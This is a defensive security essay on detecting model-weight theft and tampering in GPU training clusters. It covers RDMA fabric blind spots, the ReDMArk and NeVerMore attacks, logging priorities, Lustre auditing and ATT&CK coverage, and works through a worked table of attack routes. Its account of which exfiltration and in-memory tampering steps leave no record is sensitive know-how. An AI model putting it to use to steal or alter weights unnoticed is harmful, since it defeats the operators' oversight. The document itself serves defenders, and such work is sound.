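Malicious code in a training image can read the model's weights from GPU memory and send them to another node over the fabric. Security software on the two nodes may not record the transfer, because it bypasses the operating system. People sometimes call such attacks undetectable, but they also use that word for events that a defender could record by changing one setting.

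### Four grades of detectability

The grades below rank events by what a defender has to do to get a record of them.

| Grade | What the defender has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by default | Read the log | Someone changes a bucket's access policy |
| Recordable but switched off | Turn on a setting | Someone reads a checkpoint in an object store |
| Recordable at a cost operators refuse | Accept a large bill or slower training | The full contents of traffic on an Ethernet fabric |
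| Not observable with deployed tools | Adopt tools that few clusters have | A program reads what an earlier job left in GPU memory |

Only a fact with the last grade can be called "undetectable". Each grade applies to one fact, not to a whole attack. For example, a switch normally counts the bytes that cross each port but doesn't record whether they were weights or gradients.

Grades also change over time and differ between operators, because a new tool can make an event observable and an AI developer may accept a cost that a university refuses. A record also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it, as Hugging Face found when its alerts didn't get the priority they needed.

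### An RDMA transfer, step by step

On an ordinary network, a program asks the kernel to send each message, so monitoring software in the kernel can see it. With RDMA, the kernel helps to set up the connection and then takes no further part. Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, explain the set-up, and *SHIFT* (2025) explains the queues that programs use afterwards. A write from one machine's memory to another's goes roughly as follows:

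1. The receiving program registers a region of its memory with the network card. This produces a key that the sender has to include in its requests.
2. Each program asks the card's driver, which runs in the kernel, for an endpoint. On InfiniBand this is a queue pair, with one queue for sending and one for receiving. The driver checks whether the program may use the network.
3. The programs exchange memory addresses and keys, often over an ordinary connection.
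4. The sender puts a work request in its send queue. It then writes to a register on the card, called the doorbell, to tell the card that work is waiting.
5. The sender's card reads the data from memory and transmits it. The receiving card checks the key and the address, then writes the data into the registered region.
6. The sender's card reports that it has finished, if the sender asked for a report.

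In a remote write, the receiving machine's processor takes no part in moving the data. A remote read works the same way in the other direction, so another machine can copy the contents of its memory without its processor running any instructions for the transfer.

Linux's audit system records requests that programs make to the kernel, such as opening a connection. It can record the creation of an endpoint, but every training job creates endpoints. Programs make no kernel requests for the transfers that follow, so the audit system does not record them. According to Friese and colleagues, the driver on the Slingshot fabric authenticates a program only when it creates the endpoint.

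GPUs make the traffic even harder to follow. With GPUDirect RDMA, the network card reads GPU memory without copying the data into the server's main memory. Newer software also lets a GPU start transfers itself. *SigmaTrace* (2026) explains that these transfers are loads and stores that look like any other memory operation in the GPU's program.

A flow log records which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the contents, and it often omits RDMA traffic entirely. InfiniBand delivers RDMA traffic using its own addresses, so tools that rely on IP addresses cannot read it. The current version of RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) wraps the same traffic in ordinary IP packets, and *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that standard tools can inspect them. The operator usually has to copy these packets at the switch or the network card, because an ordinary capture on the node misses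 traffic that bypasses the kernel.

Copying all the traffic would be prohibitively expensive. If 64 servers each ran one 400-gigabit port at half capacity, they would send about 138,000 TB a day, and storing one day's traffic would cost roughly $3 million a month at Amazon's standard rates. Many GPU servers have eight such ports, so the volume and cost could be eight times higher.

A switch can instead copy the header of, say, one packet in 10,000. If each packet carries 4 KB, a 2 TB copy of a model's weights would still produce about 49,000 samples. These would show which two machines exchanged the data, and a defender could check whether the scheduler had assigned both to the same job. Many Ethernet switches support this sampling, so operators of a RoCE fabric can usually record which machines communicated, but the sampling is usually switched off.

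### What the fabric and the GPUs record

InfiniBand has no equivalent of the IP flow log, but its equipment keeps other records. Software called the fabric manager assigns addresses, routes and partitions (groups of ports that are allowed to communicate with one another).

| Source | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Partition checks | Packets rejected because they carried the wrong partition key | Any traffic between members of a partition |
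| Fabric manager | Machines that join or leave, and changes to routes and partitions | Individual transfers |
| Switch counters | Bytes, packets, errors and congestion at each port | Which program sent the data, and what it was |
| GPU health monitoring | GPU use, occupied memory, temperature, power and hardware errors | Which memory a program read, and why |

Engineers collect most of this data to find faulty cables and GPUs, and the security team may never see it. Partition changes should trigger an alert because they are rare and can connect machines that should stay apart. Rejected packets should too, although a badly configured job can also cause them.

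Byte counts are a poor way to detect weight theft. A 400-gigabit port at half capacity carries 2,160 TB a day, so copying 2 TB of weights adds less than 0.1%. The counts are more useful on machines that should have little traffic, such as a node with no job.

The performance tools that NVIDIA and AMD supply also report totals for each network card. According to SigmaTrace, they can't attribute the traffic to a particular GPU or process. SigmaTrace records individual transfers, including those a GPU starts, by watching the hardware interface between the GPU and the card. It is a research tool for finding performance problems, and someone who controls the node could presumably interfere with it. But it shows that the hardware permits detailed records of GPU-initiated traffic, even though the tools that clusters use today don't produce them.

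### The ReDMArk attacks and later defences

RDMA comes from supercomputing, where one organisation usually ran the whole machine. Cloud providers later offered it on networks that unrelated customers share. RDMA also bypasses the operating system's access controls, as *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out, so security depends heavily on the memory keys.

The keys are weak because each request includes one unencrypted. In 2020, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues warned that an attacker on the network could read sensitive data and alter packets. If those packets were writing to memory that held program code, the attacker could insert their own code.

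In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) demonstrated unauthorised memory access and denial-of-service attacks. Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities, six working attacks and eight countermeasures in the study. According to *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024), one of the main methods was packet injection, in which an attacker inserts false packets into someone else's connection.

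A year later, *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that an attacker on the same machine as the victim could inject packets without administrator rights. The attack worked even on some connections protected by IPsec, a standard form of network encryption. Encrypting traffic between machines therefore doesn't necessarily protect two users of one machine from each other. Giving each user whole nodes, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory does, prevents an attacker from sharing a machine with the victim.

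Taranov and colleagues proposed sRDMA, a protocol that authenticates and encrypts traffic using processors on the network card. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that many RDMA cards now include hardware that encrypts traffic for protocols such as Google's PSP without using the server's processor. A cluster that turns on this encryption should resist eavesdropping and forged packets from elsewhere on the network.

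No public incident report seems to describe criminals using the ReDMArk or NeVerMore attacks. These attacks are most useful to a defender as evidence that memory keys alone don't isolate tenants from each other.

### The argument that fabric attacks escape detection

A pessimistic view of the fabric rests on two premises:

1. A detection needs a recorded event.
2. Fabric traffic leaves no event that ATT&CK's data components describe.

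If both are true, an attack carried over the fabric escapes every detection built on ATT&CK.

Detection almost certainly requires a recorded event, but that event doesn't have to be the transfer itself. A hash mismatch can reveal an altered checkpoint even if nobody recorded the alteration. A login, a new job or a large upload that the attacker needed before or after the transfer can also reveal the attack.

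The premise about ATT&CK's data components is mostly right for InfiniBand and mostly wrong for RoCE. MITRE revised existing data components in version 20 but added none to the Enterprise domain. The two closest are MITRE ATT&CK's *Network Traffic Flow* (2021), which describes summaries of IP addresses, ports, protocols and volumes, and *Network Traffic Content* (2021), which covers full packet captures. MITRE updated both in late 2026. Their long lists of log sources include industrial control protocols and telephone signalling, but not RDMA, RoCE or InfiniBand.

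RoCE packets have IP addresses and ports, so samples of them fit MITRE's definition of a flow. MITRE doesn't list these samples as a log source, but a defender can add them. Native InfiniBand traffic lacks IP addresses, and InfiniBand port counters don't identify who communicated with whom. Creating an endpoint could count as OS API Execution, MITRE's data component for calls to the operating system, but a record of that call wouldn't show what crosses the network afterwards.

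The best objection to the pessimistic conclusion is that an attacker also has to use a scheduler, host or storage service that keeps logs. The strength of this objection depends on the attack.

| Attack | Other systems the attacker uses | Would their records look abnormal? |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen account's job reads a checkpoint | Login node, scheduler, file system | Yes, if someone logs file access and knows who should read the checkpoint |
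| Code in a real job copies weights to another of its nodes | None until the copy leaves the cluster | Only when it leaves |
| A co-tenant reads another tenant's memory | Scheduler, for the attacker's own job | Probably not until the data leaves |
| Code in a real job alters weights in memory | None | Probably not |

Theft usually leaves a record eventually, because the thief wants the weights elsewhere and must move them over the internet connection, through the object store or on a physical device. Defenders who can't monitor the fabric should therefore focus on monitoring those exits, including the provider's own copying services. But they may discover the theft only minutes before it is complete, and they won't know how long the attacker had been collecting data.

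An attacker who alters weights during training doesn't need to move data out of the cluster. The job will save the altered weights in its next checkpoint and compute a hash that matches them, so a later integrity check will pass. Large changes may show up as a jump in the model's error, but small ones may not.

Some training jobs keep identical copies of the weights on different GPUs and can compare the copies' hashes at intervals to detect whether someone has altered one. This comparison wouldn't help if the attacker changed the gradients before the GPUs added them, since every copy would then receive the same false update. The pessimistic argument largely holds for this kind of tampering, so the defender's best chance is to keep hostile code out of the job.

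### NIST's logging order

NIST's draft security overlay for supercomputers would put most logging effort outside the high-speed fabric. In the May 2025 draft, Guo and colleagues give the management zone the highest priority, followed by the access zone. The data storage and computing zones come last, with storage ranked above computing for the level of detail in each record. The draft takes the order from CISA's guidance to US agencies.

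The order is sensible because a parallel job can make thousands of nodes log the same event, which fills storage and may slow the computation, while the scheduler can record that job in a few entries. An intruder in the management zone can also do more damage than one on a single node, and Guo and colleagues warn operators to be especially careful about reducing logs of privileged actions.

But a model's weights are in the last two zones, in GPU memory during training and in the file system or object store afterwards. Suppose an intruder uses a researcher's stolen account to submit a job that reads another team's checkpoint. An operator who follows the order and runs out of money after the access zone will have records of the login and the job, but both may look normal, and neither shows which checkpoint the job read.

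The draft doesn't require this outcome, since it tells operators to allocate resources "according to the risks that need to be managed through logging". An AI developer can keep the general order, with most file activity at the bottom of the list, but make an exception for checkpoints, the programs that read them and any node that holds final weights.

The logs also have to survive an attack. Many compute nodes have no disk, so if the central logging service fails, the nodes still produce logs but have nowhere to store them. The draft calls for a fast response to such failures. A defender should treat an outage of the logging service as a possible attack until someone finds the cause.

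Guo and colleagues write that "encrypting traffic over internal connections may not be practical at this time". They suggest using private networks that outside machines can't reach instead, and expect encryption to become more feasible as hardware improves. But a private network doesn't stop a co-tenant or a compromised node that is already connected to it. A developer whose cards support encryption should measure its effect on a real training job before deciding to leave the traffic unencrypted.

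Ordinary monitoring tools also have trouble at the edge of the cluster, where the draft warns that large transfers through the access zone can overwhelm them. It suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic so that researchers' transfers continue at full speed. The tool can then report a theft but can't block it.

The logging order and the sentence on encryption come from the 2025 draft, so an operator should check them against the final version that Guo and colleagues published in May 2026.

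### Auditing a parallel file system

The most useful exception to NIST's order is a record of who opens checkpoints. Lustre moves file data over RDMA, but a program normally has to open a file through the kernel and Lustre's metadata server first. Both can record the open request, even though neither monitors the data crossing the fabric.

Lustre can write such events to a changelog, a list of operations on the file system. Recent versions can include the user, the client machine and failed attempts to open a file. An administrator has to turn the changelog on and add file openings to the events it records. Software must also read the changelog and clear old entries, or the changelog will keep growing on the metadata server.

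The log needs little storage, but bursts of activity are a problem. If a job with 16,000 processes writes one checkpoint file per process every hour, it opens 384,000 files a day. At 200 bytes per record, the log grows by about 77 MB a day.

Now suppose the training software is on the same file system and each process opens 5,000 Python files when it starts. One restart then causes 80 million file opens. If they happen within five minutes, the server has to log about 267,000 a second while thousands of GPUs wait. Eight restarts a day add 128 GB to the log. Few operators would accept the delays, so most leave the log off.

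Keeping checkpoints on a separate file system, with its own metadata server, solves most of this. The operator can log every file opened there without logging the file system that holds the software, which avoids the overhead that makes operators refuse to log checkpoint access. Packing the Python files into one container image also helps, because each node then opens a single large file.

A record that a file was opened doesn't show how much of it a program read. Lustre's job statistics can add the number of bytes each job read and wrote, with little overhead because they are running totals. An intruder with root on the node can falsify the job number as well as the user's identity, so a defender should check the node's network address against the scheduler's records.

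Guo and colleagues consider regular integrity checks of a whole parallel file system infeasible, and in many cases periodic malware scans as well. Checking only the checkpoints is much easier. If 1,000 processes split a 14 TB checkpoint and each hashes 1 GB per second, they finish in 14 seconds.

### Isolation, encryption and power measurement

Several newer controls could make the fabric safer or easier to monitor, but they differ in cost and in whether they produce a record.

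**Network-card processors.** *RoCE BALBOA* argues that the missing security functions belong on programmable network cards, where they can run without involving the kernel in each transfer. If the cloud provider or a separate team administers the card, it can also keep monitoring after an intruder gains root on the node. On many clusters, the node's own administrator can reconfigure the card, which removes this advantage.

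Defenders can use the same hardware to inspect a node. Semiconductor Engineering's *Remote Direct Memory Introspection (Rice, Duke, MIT)* describes a system that uses RDMA cards to examine a machine's memory for signs of an attack. An intruder who controls the operating system can't easily falsify what the defender sees, because the reads bypass it. Such a system requires very broad access to memory, so its credentials need as much protection as the scheduler's.

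**Switch-enforced access control.** *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) proposed moving RDMA security into programmable switches, noting that existing RDMA systems "cannot produce audit trails for forensics". *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* had already named unauditable data access as a danger for storage. A switch processes every packet that crosses it, even if the nodes are compromised, so it is a good place for both access checks and logs. This approach requires programmable switches, which most InfiniBand fabrics lack.

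**Slingshot isolation for Kubernetes.** Slingshot can divide a fabric into virtual networks, and its switches can block traffic between them. The driver checks Linux user IDs to decide who may join each network. This check fails with containers because someone with root inside a container can choose any user ID there. Checking the user ID outside the container doesn't help on Kubernetes either, because Kubernetes runs all containers under one user.

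Friese and colleagues changed the driver to check the container's network namespace, which programs inside can't alter. Each job that requests the fabric gets its own virtual network, and its containers won't start without one. After the job ends, the system waits 30 seconds before reusing the network's number, so that a leftover container can't reach the next tenant. They tested the overhead for communication and job start-up and describe it as minimal.

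Watson and colleagues installed this system on Isambard-AI. The version they had couldn't share a virtual network between jobs, so each job needed its own. This is safer, but it prevents a training job from using the fabric to exchange data with a separate evaluation job. The isolation also does not protect a job from malicious code running inside it, because that code is on the same virtual network.

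Data is also exposed inside the server, on the PCIe links that connect GPUs to the processor. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier research in which someone with a device on this link reconstructed a model exactly from the traffic. Another attack used modified drivers on a neighbouring machine to copy GPU memory through idle link capacity while the model kept running. Ordinary security logs would probably not show either attack.

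Confidential computing on recent NVIDIA GPUs encrypts traffic on PCIe and on NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Jain and colleagues cite added delays of about 10 to 20% when serving a model. The effect on training may differ, but if a $46 million training run took 10% longer, the extra GPU time would cost $4.6 million. The weights also remain unencrypted in GPU memory, where access rules protect them from other software but not from someone who can probe the chip. The protection has to cover every machine in the job, since one unprotected machine would receive the weights in readable form.

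**Power-based job identification.** An external power meter can reveal what a computer is running without slowing it down. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) put one sensor on the power supply of a 36-node rack. They ran 12 scientific programs 50 times each and trained a classifier to recognise them from the current they drew. At best, 97% of the classifier's identifications of a program were correct, and it identified 95% of that program's runs.

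The method suits cryptocurrency mining, which uses a lot of power for a long time. An intruder can make a miner look idle on a dashboard, as in ShadowRay 2.0, but can't edit an external meter's readings. Copos and Peisert did not test the method against anyone trying to evade it, and their rack had no GPUs. They also left out programs that mainly test storage, because their sensor couldn't detect storage activity. A thief copying a checkpoint would probably be just as hard to detect.

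## Coverage: grading an example cluster technique by technique

A team can't monitor every part of a training cluster, so it has to decide which gaps matter most. Many teams decide by coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques they have some protection against. They usually show it as a heatmap, an ATT&CK matrix with the covered techniques in green.

### Four meanings of "covered"

A green cell can stand for any of four claims. They have different answers for Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) on a cluster that keeps checkpoints in a bucket and has default log settings:

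| Claim | Checkpoints in the bucket |
|---|---|
| The technique applies here | Yes |
| A control blocks it | Only for requests from outside the cluster's network |
| A record would show it | No, because the log of object reads is off |
| Someone would act in time | No, because nobody gets an alert |

The team may still have a detection rule for this technique, perhaps from a public collection. Because the rule is tagged T1530, the team's software colours the cell green, even though the rule is searching an empty log. Software can count tags, but the team needs a test to find out whether a log exists or how fast people respond. Feffer (2026) points out in *Beyond the Heatmap* that two organisations with the same green cell can have very different abilities.

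*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends first measuring how much of an attacker's behaviour appears in the records, and then how much of that the rules detect. A team that measures only the second can't tell a weak rule from a missing log. The guide also treats detection, alerting and response as separate, since a system can detect an attack without the alert reaching an analyst.

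An alert that reaches the queue may still get lost there. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks.

### An example cluster

Suppose a company trains one large model with Slurm on rented GPU nodes. InfiniBand connects the nodes, which share a Lustre file system that holds the home directories, software and newest checkpoints. The company copies every checkpoint to a cloud object store. It prepares training data on a managed Kubernetes cluster, where a service account called "evaluator" can also read the checkpoints to test the model.

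The company logs sign-ins, Slurm jobs and requests to the Kubernetes API server. It has not turned on security monitoring on the nodes, network flow logs or the log of object reads.

The table lists possible steps in an attack, from the first foothold to the removal of the weights. "None" means ATT&CK has no entry specific enough for a defender to know which event to record. The illustrative grades show what the company would have to do to record each step.

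| What the attacker does | ATT&CK entry | Trust boundary crossed | Main control | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in with a stolen researcher account | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Internet to login node | Multi-factor authentication | Recorded |
| Gets a poisoned package into a training image | Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools (T1195.001) | Public package index to build machine | A week's delay and fixed hashes | Switched off |
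| Reads a pod's service account token | Steal Application Access Token (T1528) | Container to Kubernetes API server | No token for pods that don't need one | Switched off |
| Takes the node's cloud credentials | Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) | Pod to cloud control plane | Blocking pods from the metadata service | Switched off |
| Starts a pod as "evaluator" | Deploy Container (T1610) | One service account to another | Limits on who can create pods | Recorded |
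| Submits a Slurm job from the stolen account | None | Login node to GPU nodes | A separate account for production training | Recorded |
| Forges a MUNGE credential | None | One user to any user | Prompt fixes, and no key in node images | Not observable |
| Reads a checkpoint on Lustre as another user | None | GPU node to storage servers | Cryptographic proof of identity | Too costly |
| Moves weights to another node over the fabric | None | One GPU node to another | Fabric partitions | Not observable |
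| Reads a checkpoint from the bucket | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | Cluster to object store | A narrow role for each run | Switched off |
| Copies the checkpoint into an outside bucket | Transfer Data to Cloud Account (T1537) | Company's cloud account to the attacker's | An organisation-wide rule against outside copies | Switched off |
| Uploads the weights over the internet | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Cluster to internet | An outbound bandwidth limit | Switched off |

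Small design changes would alter the grades. For example, using a separate Lustre file system for checkpoints would change the Lustre row from "too costly" to "switched off".

Some of the "none" entries are also debatable. An analyst could classify the fabric transfer as Remote Data Staging (T1074.002), which covers gathering stolen data on one machine before exfiltrating it. But a defender looking for new files or copy commands would miss weights that go straight from one GPU's memory to another's.

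ATT&CK has an entry for eight of the twelve steps. If the company has a rule tagged with each of those eight entries, it can report 100% coverage of the techniques that apply to it. Only two of those rules, for the stolen account and the new pod, have records to search, so a stricter count gives 25%. Both counts leave out the four steps with no entry, including the two the company can't observe at all.

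### Why a percentage misleads

A thief needs only one route that gets the weights out of the company, not all twelve steps. A coverage percentage doesn't show how the steps connect.

Suppose the company installs security monitoring on its Kubernetes nodes. Four of its eight rules now have records, so its stricter coverage figure doubles to 50%. An intruder in a data-preparation pod then reads the pod's token, takes the node's cloud credentials and starts a new pod as "evaluator". Suppose the company has a 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 chance of noticing these steps in time to stop the theft. If it detects each step independently, it misses all three with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, so it notices at least one with probability 0.88. The intruder still has to read and copy the checkpoint, but the company has no log of those steps, so they don't change the result. Before the new monitoring, the company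 could have noticed only the new pod, with probability 0.4.

An attacker can also steal a checkpoint through a poisoned package in the training job. The malicious code uses the job's own cloud role to read the checkpoint and copy it to an outside bucket. The company has no record of either action, so its chance of noticing each one is zero. A public warning about the package has perhaps a 0.1 chance of arriving in time. The chance of noticing this theft is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, the same as before the company doubled its coverage, and adding rules for other techniques would not raise it.

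The Kubernetes monitoring was still useful, because it would have raised the average chance of noticing attackers from 0.25 to 0.49 if they chose between the two routes at random. Many attackers use whatever opening they find, as the cryptocurrency miners did. But someone who has studied this cluster would choose the training job, so the chance of noticing an attacker on the weakest route is the better measure of protection against a capable thief.

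### What happens without independence

Detections on a real cluster are rarely independent. The same monitoring software would record the stolen token and the stolen node credentials, so an intruder who disables it leaves the company only one of its three chances to notice, with probability 0.4. The same few people also read all the alerts. If nobody reads them one day in five, and the original chances hold on the other days, the company notices the Kubernetes route with probability 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.70. Unread alerts are a realistic worry, since much of the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend.

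Dependence can also help, because an analyst who investigates one alert may find the other steps. If the three individual chances are right but their dependence is unknown, the chance of noticing at least one step is between 0.6 (the largest of the three) and 1.

For the route through the training job, the lower limit and the upper limit (the sum of the three chances) are both 0.1. The company's weakest result therefore depends only on the estimate of 0.1 and the two missing records, not on the independence assumption.

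### Which addition helps most

If the chance of noticing one step rises from *p* to *q*, the chance of missing the whole route is multiplied by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The same improvement therefore prevents more thefts on a route where the company usually misses them than on one it already watches well. The table compares three possible additions by the chance that a theft succeeds unnoticed, assuming that the thief switches to another exit if the company blocks one.

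| Single addition | Kubernetes route | Training-job route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Better alert on new pods (0.4 to 0.7) | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Organisation-wide rule against copies to outside buckets | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Alert on unexpected checkpoint reads (0 to 0.6) | 0.05 | 0.36 |

The alert on checkpoint reads is the best of these. It helps on both routes because each includes a read from the bucket, and the log it needs would cost only a few hundred dollars for a 60-day training run.

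The rule against outside copies doesn't help here on its own because the thief can upload the weights over the internet instead. A bandwidth limit alone wouldn't help either, since the thief could have the provider make the copy. The company needs both controls to gain any protection. It should have both even if it has the alert, because malicious code in the training job could take the weights from GPU memory without accessing the bucket.

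An alert also has to arrive quickly, since a thief may need less than half an hour to copy the weights. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense scores log sources on six measures, including how soon records arrive, how much noise they contain and how hard they are for an attacker to evade. Google's hourly usage logs would score badly on speed. The score leaves out cost because it varies between teams.

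### Studies of ATT&CK coverage

Researchers have mostly studied coverage on ordinary company computers. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) compared the October 2022 detection rules of three commercial products. They checked which of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK had at least one rule.

| Product | Tagged rules | Techniques with a rule | With a rule rated high-risk |
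|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk rating |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

Coverage fell from around 50% to around 25% when the researchers counted only the rules that analysts would probably look at first. Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions to work out why. The most common reason, which applied to 21 techniques, was that the suggested detection didn't work well. The 53 included two that matter on a training cluster. Detecting Steal Application Access Token depends too much on each customer's own applications, and detecting Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure, which includes creating snapshots, requires linking several events. Vendors have added rules since 2022, so these gaps may have closed.

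Virkud and colleagues then looked at 37 threats, such as particular malware families, that appeared by name in the rules of at least two of the products. For 19 of them, no two products shared any technique label. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for the same suspicious use of a Windows network tool, but Elastic filed its rule under Command and Control and Splunk under Exfiltration. A company that switched products could therefore change its heatmap without detecting anything new.

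The study compared rules and labels but didn't run attacks, so it can't show how often the products catch real intruders. When the researchers presented their results to MITRE, one staff member argued that inconsistent labels may not be a problem. That seems right for explaining an alert to an analyst, but inconsistent labels make percentages from different products hard to compare.

A rule can also become weaker after a team has counted it as coverage. When a rule causes too many false alarms, analysts usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of the 329 techniques Sigma covered, 84 had only one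 rule, and maintainers were no quicker to remove exclusions from those rules than from others.

An attacker without special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's path, avoiding the rule by choosing the right file name. On a training cluster, a team tired of false alarms could easily exclude every program named "python", and an intruder could then avoid the rule by giving malware that name. The rule would keep its ATT&CK tag despite the exclusion, so the heatmap wouldn't change.

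Feffer proposes measuring coverage of a technique as the share of its known implementations, the distinct ways of carrying it out, that a team's rules detect. For example, an attacker could read a checkpoint from a bucket through the job's role, through a signed link, or from an outside account after changing the bucket's policy. A rule that detects only the policy change would score 1 out of 3. Feffer's team at MITRE also scores how easily an attacker could evade each rule and how well the rule separates attacks from normal work. The team's free calculator computes these scores automatically, but the team has so far mapped log fields only for Windows, so the operator of a Slurm cluster would have to map its own.

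MITRE also tests products by imitating known attackers. MITRE (2025) tested products from 11 vendors in a round based partly on the criminal group Scattered Spider, and included attacks on cloud infrastructure for the first time. These tests are better evidence of detection than a count of tags. But a good result is weak evidence of how a product would perform on GPU nodes, where the operator may be unwilling to install it.

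### What RAND's list and ATLAS add

Two other catalogues cover attacks that a table built from ATT&CK would miss. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They include stolen credentials, software flaws, physical access to servers, tampering with hardware before delivery, and bribing or threatening staff. The example table has none of the last three, and an engineer with legitimate access could skip most of its steps.

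RAND also estimates how feasible each attack is for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies. ATT&CK has no such estimates. Multi-factor authentication might stop an amateur with a stolen password, while a state agency could attack the cluster's hardware suppliers instead. A company can use these estimates to decide which routes it has to defend, but many of RAND's categories are too broad to design a detection from. For example, a forged MUNGE credential would count as an attack on the access control system, which doesn't help a defender find the right log.

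MITRE ATLAS is a companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It covers poisoned training data, malicious model files and attempts to copy a model by sending it many queries through its public interface. The last of these produces an imitation of the model rather than its weights, and the attacker never enters the training cluster. For theft by ordinary intrusion, ATLAS refers readers to ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic, so it adds little about schedulers, storage or networks.

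ATLAS is growing quickly, though. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reported in May 2026 that its latest project with members had helped add or update more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies. The site now has a filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones, which makes it easier to include attacks demonstrated by researchers while not treating them as common. The Center planned to identify data sources and detections for these attacks during 2026, so a defender should check which techniques have them before relying on ATLAS for alerts.

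For the example company, RAND's list would add rows for insiders, physical access and hardware suppliers, and ATLAS would add rows for poisoned data and copying through the public interface. The company would still need to write its own detections for the Slurm rows.

### Setting requirements from the table

A table like this is a reasonable basis for a cluster's security requirements because each row can become something specific to test. For example, "Protect checkpoints" is hard to audit, but it can be replaced with "Only these three roles may read the bucket, and someone can cut off any other reader within ten minutes." The table also shows which steps several routes share, which helps a team with limited money choose between controls. Working through a route makes it harder to overlook an exit like copying inside the cloud.

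The main objection to any such table is that it lists only the attacks its authors thought of, and an attacker can look for one they missed. General measures, such as narrow permissions, isolated storage and a second person's approval for access to weights, can stop attacks that nobody has listed. A team that funds only what appears in the table may neglect these measures.

Requirements based on coverage also encourage people to fill cells. Virkud and colleagues warn that covering every technique could mean accepting poor rules. They also spoke to a risk assessment company whose customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". They consider catalogues of defences, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, better suited to judging how well prepared an organisation is. But those catalogues don't show whether a particular product works, and Hamer and colleagues found that matching their controls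 to attacks is subjective too.

For a training cluster, it makes most sense to take the minimum requirements from a general set of controls, such as NIST's overlay, and use the table to find where they fail. The company should report the chance of detecting each important attack route instead of a single percentage, and recalculate the results whenever it changes the cluster.

These chances should come from exercises. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends imitating an attack according to a known plan, so that the team knows what happened without relying on the system it is testing. A company could copy a dummy checkpoint along each route and time the response. A few trials give only a rough estimate. If the team notices three copies out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true chance of noticing a copy runs from about 0.15 to 0.95. But even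 one trial can reveal that a log is switched off.
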